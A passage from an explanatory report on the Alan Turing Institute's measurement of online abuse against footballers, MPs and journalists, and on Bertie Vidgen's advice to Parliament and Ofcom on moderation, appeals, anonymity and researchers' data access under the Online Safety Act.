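A classifier can score well on test sentences and still miscount abuse in real posts. Suppose it is right about 95% of abusive tweets and 95% of harmless ones, and that 3.5% of tweets are abusive. It would flag about 8% of all tweets, more than twice the true share, and most of those tweets would be harmless. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared detection models' performance on HateCheck and on tweets sampled at random from a single day in 2022. The models' average precision, which summarises precision across different levels of recall, averaged 87.2% on HateCheck but only 9.4% on the random tweets, partly because they confused offensive language with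 hate. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the two general-purpose language models among them were small even then, so the result is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. It still supports testing any classifier on a random sample of the posts it will be counting, as Vidgen's team did.

### What the count leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would have measured only part of the abuse that footballers receive. The team studied only public tweets in English and had no access to direct messages, which earlier research had shown to be a common route for abuse. They also left out the Women's Super League, which they thought needed separate research.

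The team defined abuse broadly and counted every abusive tweet equally. A tweet telling a player to "get a life" adds as much to the total of 59,871 as one containing a racist slur, so the total does not measure harm. It also does not show how much abuse people saw, because the team did not examine how many people viewed each tweet, how long it stayed online or what Twitter did about it. The 2.6% figure covers tweets to a small group of well-known men, so it is not comparable with the national estimates of abuse.

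### Footballers, MPs and journalists

The Turing team later extended the method to other public figures. Burke-Moore and colleagues analysed 45.5 million tweets to 4,602 footballers, MPs and journalists. Vidgen was not an author, though they thanked him for his part in the earlier work.

| | Men: tweets flagged as abusive | Women: tweets flagged as abusive | Days of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
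| Footballers | 2.5% | 0.9% | 579 |
| MPs | 11.4% | 9.4% | 425 |
| Journalists | 7.3% | 6.8% | 183 |

Footballers received the least abuse and MPs the most, both as a share of tweets and in tweets per week. Abuse of MPs was also more constant. In an average week about two-thirds of MPs received some, compared with 15% of male footballers and 3% of female footballers. In all three groups, men received more abuse than women, even after the researchers allowed for the number of tweets and followers each person had.

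The paper's title makes a different claim, that journalists are the most likely to receive abuse. That claim comes from a statistical model that compares people with similar numbers of followers, tweets received and tweets posted. In that model, journalists received abuse at nearly 12 times the footballers' rate, and MPs at between five and six times the footballers' rate.

The ranking of journalists above MPs depends on how the model handles time. Suppose a journalist and a footballer each receive 1,000 tweets, 50 of them abusive, but the researchers follow the journalist for 183 days and the footballer for 579. The share of abusive tweets is the same, but the model, as the researchers describe it, adjusts for the length of collection as well as the number of tweets received, which makes the journalist's rate of abuse look about three times higher. Without the adjustment for time, the figures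 fall to about 3.7 times the footballers' rate for journalists and 4.0 times for MPs. Both are still much higher than the rate for footballers, but they are too close to each other to put either group clearly first.

The ranking would be hard to check. The team relied on Twitter's free academic access, which no longer exists, and their collection ended when they lost access on 14 March 2023. Twitter's terms also prevented them from publishing the tweets, so outsiders cannot simply reanalyse them. A new study would need data on whatever terms X (formerly Twitter) will offer, or a legal right of access for researchers.

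## What did Vidgen advise Parliament and Ofcom, and what came of it?

Vidgen and the Turing advised Parliament and Ofcom to look at how platforms moderate content as well as how much they delete. They wanted platforms to define hate clearly, use AI under human supervision, explain their decisions, hear appeals and share data with researchers. The Online Safety Act has provisions on most of these subjects, but it is much harder to show that the advice led to any of those provisions. The best evidence of influence is a Petitions Committee report that cites Vidgen by name.

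### Moderation without bans

In their 2019 evidence to the Lords, Vidgen and Margetts complained that public debate about moderation focused mostly on bans. A platform can also stop a post from earning money, leave it out of search results, put a warning on it or limit how often people share it. They argued that a platform that can only ban can deal with only the most extreme content. They also thought the choice of measure should depend on the poster's motive. Cutting off advertising income might work against people who spread falsehoods for money, while limits on sharing might work better against politicians who want attention.

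The Institute developed the idea in its 2020 response to Ofcom on the video-sharing rules. The response listed 13 measures that constrain how people find, view or post content, and the report that Ofcom then commissioned listed 14. In their summary of the report, Vidgen, Burden and Margetts explained that each measure puts some friction on users, which should be proportionate to the likely harm. A platform might remove a threat, for example, but only limit the sharing of an ambiguous joke. They described moderation in four steps: define hate, identify it, choose how to handle it, and let users appeal.

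One of the 14 measures is "shadow banning", where a platform hides a user's posts without telling them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that, according to the report, the practice has some value. But it is hard to reconcile with the last step, because people cannot appeal against a ban they do not know about.

There was also little evidence that the milder measures worked, as Vidgen and Margetts admitted. Three years later The Alan Turing Institute could give Ofcom only a few figures. Twitter had found that prompting users to read articles before sharing them raised readership by 40%, and a Facebook employee had said that warning labels cut the sharing of Donald Trump's false posts by about 8%. Both figures came from inside the companies, and neither was about hate. Ofcom has since reviewed the research on hate speech in a discussion paper. According to ERC's *Ofcom publishes a discussion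 paper on hate speech classification*, the paper identified gaps and tested the classifiers that such studies often rely on.

Ellen Judson of the think tank Demos objected more broadly that moderation of any kind comes too late. She told the Petitions Committee that platforms should be designed to make abuse less likely, for instance by limiting who a new account can message at first. Vidgen agreed that moderation could not make up for bad platform design, so they differed mainly in emphasis.

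The Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content and to remove it quickly once they know about it. It leaves them largely free to decide how to handle legal posts between adults. Ofcom has also taken up a problem that Vidgen and Margetts raised in 2019, after the Christchurch terrorist attack. Copies of the killer's video had spread faster than platforms could remove them. Vidgen and Margetts suggested making detection tools more sensitive during such a surge, accepting more false alarms, and quarantining doubtful posts for later review. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms should have plans for handling surges of illegal content in a crisis.

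### AI with human review

Vidgen argued for using AI because people alone cannot review so much content. But he told the Petitions Committee that platforms must take responsibility for what their software does, explain each decision and let users challenge it. He said they must also decide what counts as hate before building the software. The 2021 report called for AI to supplement human moderators, not replace them.

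The companies gave MPs a more confident account of automation. TikTok said 94% of the content it removed came down before any user reported it, according to the Petitions Committee's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2022). Like other removal figures, this one leaves out abuse the platform missed. Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust told the committee that platforms employed too few human moderators and trained them too little.

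The Institute wanted Ofcom to make platforms publish how accurate their hate detection software is, perhaps by testing it on academic datasets. Publication is a good idea, but Ofcom would learn more from tests on a random sample of each platform's own content, given the gap between models' results on HateCheck and on random tweets.

The Act lets Ofcom recommend automated detection in its codes of practice, though not for analysing private messages. Ofcom must first consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. These safeguards address risks that Vidgen described, but many others had warned about them too.

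### Appeals

The Institute told Ofcom that platforms will always make some mistakes, so they should explain removals, hear challenges quickly and restore posts that they took down wrongly. It generally opposed using the same metrics for every platform, but it made an exception for appeals and proposed four:

- the median time that users take to challenge a removal
- the mean time that the platform takes to decide the challenge and act on it
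- whether the platform explains removals to users
- the percentage of content that the platform reinstates

The Institute argued that Ofcom should monitor the reinstatement rate but set no target for it. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 20 of them wrongly, and restores those 20, its reinstatement rate is 2%. If Ofcom required at least 10%, the platform could comply by wrongly removing another 89 posts and restoring them all. A maximum would be no better, because a platform could stay under it by rejecting valid appeals.

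All four metrics concern posts that a platform took down, but people who receive abuse usually complain about posts that the platform left up. Katie Price, whose disabled son Harvey has received a lot of abuse, told the Petitions Committee that she reported comments and never heard back. The 2021 report described failing to act on harmful content as a mistake too, but these metrics would not measure it.

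The Institute paid more attention to user reporting in 2022. It described an experiment in which people were more likely to report a rude comment if they had clear information about how to. It also warned that users can abuse reporting tools, citing a conservative group that organised its members to report LGBTQ+ groups on Facebook.

Reporting was a priority under the video-sharing rules. In its *VSP Strategy Refresh Report*, Ofcom wanted all users to have effective tools for reporting content and making complaints. The Act now requires platforms to accept complaints from people who report illegal content and from people whose posts the platform removes as illegal. Under Ofcom's first codes, large or riskier services should also set targets for the speed and accuracy of their decisions on appeals. An accuracy target avoids the problem with reinstatement targets, because correctly upholding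 a removal counts as a success.

### Anonymity

Katie Price's petition, which almost 700,000 people signed, called for a law requiring verified identification to open a social media account. Vidgen told MPs that anonymity was one of several causes of abuse. Theory and qualitative research suggested that people behave worse when they face no consequences and cannot see the effect on their target. But he had seen less quantitative research that followed users over time, and plenty of abuse came from identifiable people, some of whom did not think they were being abusive. He also wanted to protect anonymity for dissidents, journalists and people exploring their identity.

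He distinguished anonymity from traceability, which is whether a platform or the police can find an account's owner. The distinction helps explain Twitter's surprising claim that 99% of the accounts it took down over racist abuse after the Euro 2020 final were not anonymous. Stephen Kinsella of Clean up the Internet told the committee that Twitter was counting any account linked to an email address or phone number as not anonymous. His group opened an account with a Mickey Mouse email address and a £10 phone bought with cash.

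The other figures did not settle the question either. Stone said that anonymous accounts were behind 40% of online antisemitic incidents in one month. That would show a link only if anonymous accounts produced less than 40% of all posts, and the committee's report does not give their share.

Kinsella wanted every user to be able to verify their identity and to block all unverified users. He cited a poll in which more than 80% of users said they would like to be able to verify themselves. He did not think the proposal restricted anyone's speech, because unverified users would keep their accounts and could still post.

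Judson disagreed, arguing that the filter would block people for lacking identification even if they had never abused anyone. Some people have no bank account to verify themselves with, and others cannot risk a leak of their data. She feared a two-tier system in which people who need anonymity could join a platform but not take part in public debate.

Kinsella's own example supports Judson's objection. If the footballer Marcus Rashford turned on the filter, unverified users could not reply to him, and his followers would not see their replies either. One famous person's choice would therefore shut many people out of a public conversation, though that restriction may be justified to protect someone under attack. Vidgen nevertheless supported letting users avoid content from anonymous people, and he preferred choice to a general rule. He did not say how he would deal with Judson's objection.

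The Petitions Committee rejected compulsory identification and recommended the optional filter. It also asked Ofcom to research forms of verification that would exclude as few people as possible. It concluded that the police can usually trace the owner of an anonymous account but lack the resources to do so at scale. Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft Bill, told the Commons in January 2022 that his committee also wanted a faster way to identify abusers (Parallel Parliament (2022)).

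The Act adopted the optional approach. The largest platforms, in Category 1, must let adult users verify their identity and filter out unverified users. The filter depends on verification, not anonymity, so it would let through a verified user with a false name and block an unverified user who uses their real one.

These duties have been delayed because they apply only to platforms on an Ofcom register, which Ofcom postponed while the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged the Category 1 rules in court. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025. Ofcom then planned to publish the register in July 2026 and to consult on the extra duties. On that timetable, the verification and filtering duties would still not be enforceable at the end of 2026.

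### Legal but harmful content

Vidgen ended his evidence by asking the Petitions Committee to push for clearer and more standardised definitions. He said that if a definition is precise, even people who disagree with it know what they are challenging.

The Institute had already told Ofcom that the hardest cases for platforms were dubious statistics quoted to attack a group, slurs used by members of the group they refer to, people expressing hatred of their own group, and jokes that could either mock prejudice or spread it. It wanted platforms to publish rules for such cases, with worked examples.

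The advice was less consistent about whether platforms should share the same rules. In 2019 Vidgen and Margetts called for industry-wide standards on harmful content, including legal content. In 2020 the Institute accepted that each platform would decide for itself what to allow, and asked mainly that platforms be open about those decisions. The second position is more realistic, but it would not produce the standardisation that Vidgen asked MPs for in 2021.

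William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust, who helped to devise the duty of care behind the Bill, proposed a risk-based general duty on platforms to protect users from "reasonably foreseeable" harm, a phrase he took from workplace safety law. Platforms would look for any harm arising from the way they operate, and Parliament and Ofcom would then decide which risks to prioritise. He called the draft Bill's duty on content harmful to adults "extremely weak", because it only required platforms to follow their own terms when dealing with such content.

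Perrin's duty could cover harms that nobody had thought to define. Judson saw the same advantage, warning that a fixed list lets platforms ignore anything not on it. But a general duty leaves platforms less certain about what they must do, and a cautious company might remove too much content. Vidgen's request for definitions addresses that risk, though agreeing on them could take years. The two ideas are compatible, since a regulator can define the worst harms within a general duty.

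Critics of the Bill objected to regulating legal speech at all. Ruth Smeeth of Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, told the Petitions Committee that the same rules should apply online and offline. She also thought the Bill's definition of harm was very poor. Other witnesses replied that abuse already silences people. Joe Mulhall of the anti-racism group HOPE not Hate argued that dealing with abuse would increase free speech online.

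The joint committee sought a compromise. According to Kinsella's *Further reflections on the Joint Committee report* (2022), the committee recommended replacing the adult duty that Perrin had criticised and put more emphasis on platforms' design and systems. Perrin, Woods and Walsh welcomed the report in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee* (2021). Matthew Lesh thought it did nothing to reduce the "gigantic threats" to free speech and privacy. He argued in the Adam Smith Institute's *Response to Joint Committee on Draft Online Safety Bill report* that existing law already applied online and that the real problem was enforcing it.

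The critics won much of this argument. In November 2022 the government dropped the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, and it never adopted Perrin's general duty. Instead, the Act requires the largest platforms to apply their own terms of service consistently and to give adults tools for avoiding certain kinds of legal content. This content includes abuse of people with particular protected characteristics, according to Ofcom's *ISD reports into online terrorism, violence and hate* (2023). This duty also cannot take effect until the register is published.

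The Act therefore defines some legal hate, but the definition leaves out most of what Vidgen's team counted as abuse. Only about 8.6% of the abusive tweets in the football study mentioned a protected characteristic, so the tools for avoiding hate would probably not cover most ordinary insults to players. The filter for unverified users might block some of those insults.

### Data for researchers

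Vidgen told the Petitions Committee that researchers could not properly establish what causes online abuse because the platforms hold the data. Judson made the same complaint and mentioned that Facebook had shut down a research project at New York University. The Institute also wanted Ofcom to encourage platforms to share data with start-ups. It argued that the posts platforms remove are often the most useful for training detection software, and that outsiders rarely see them.

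Vidgen and Margetts accepted that some of this information is commercially sensitive. Privacy is a harder problem, because a collection of removed posts may identify the people who wrote them and the people they attacked. Judson wanted stronger access rights that took privacy into account.

The Act gave researchers no right to platforms' data, but it required Ofcom to report on the subject. Ofcom's report, published in July 2025, set out several options, including new legal duties on platforms and an independent body to manage access. By then Parliament had passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets ministers make regulations on researchers' access to data but does not itself grant access. The European Union has gone further. Since October 2025, its Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms.

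### Evidence of influence

The Petitions Committee's report uses the Turing's estimate that 10–20% of people in the UK have received online abuse. It cites Vidgen on the need for better measurement, the weak quantitative evidence on anonymity, the difference between anonymity and traceability, and the value of letting users avoid anonymous content. The committee concluded that there was too little evidence to call anonymity the main cause of abuse. Vidgen's testimony clearly contributed to that conclusion, though other witnesses made similar points. The committee also recommended a general duty like Perrin's, so it did not simply follow Vidgen.

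His influence on the Act is much less certain. In February 2022, within a month of the committee's report, the government announced that it would add the verification and filtering duties to the Bill. But a minister had already told the committee the government was considering the idea, Kinsella had a detailed proposal, and the MP Siobhan Baillie had introduced her own bill on it. The government might well have added the duties without Vidgen's evidence. The committee was also dissatisfied with the government's formal reply in March and called for further action (WiredGov's *Petitions Committee welcomes Government response to Tackling Online Abuse report*).

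As a specialist adviser to the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, Vidgen had a better opportunity to influence it. But its minutes do not record what he advised, so it is impossible to separate his contribution from those of its members, witnesses and other advisers.

Ofcom commissioned the 2021 report to inform its guidance on video-sharing platforms, but that does not show which recommendations it accepted. The guidance has since lapsed with the video-sharing rules, although Ofcom described those rules as a test bed for the Act.
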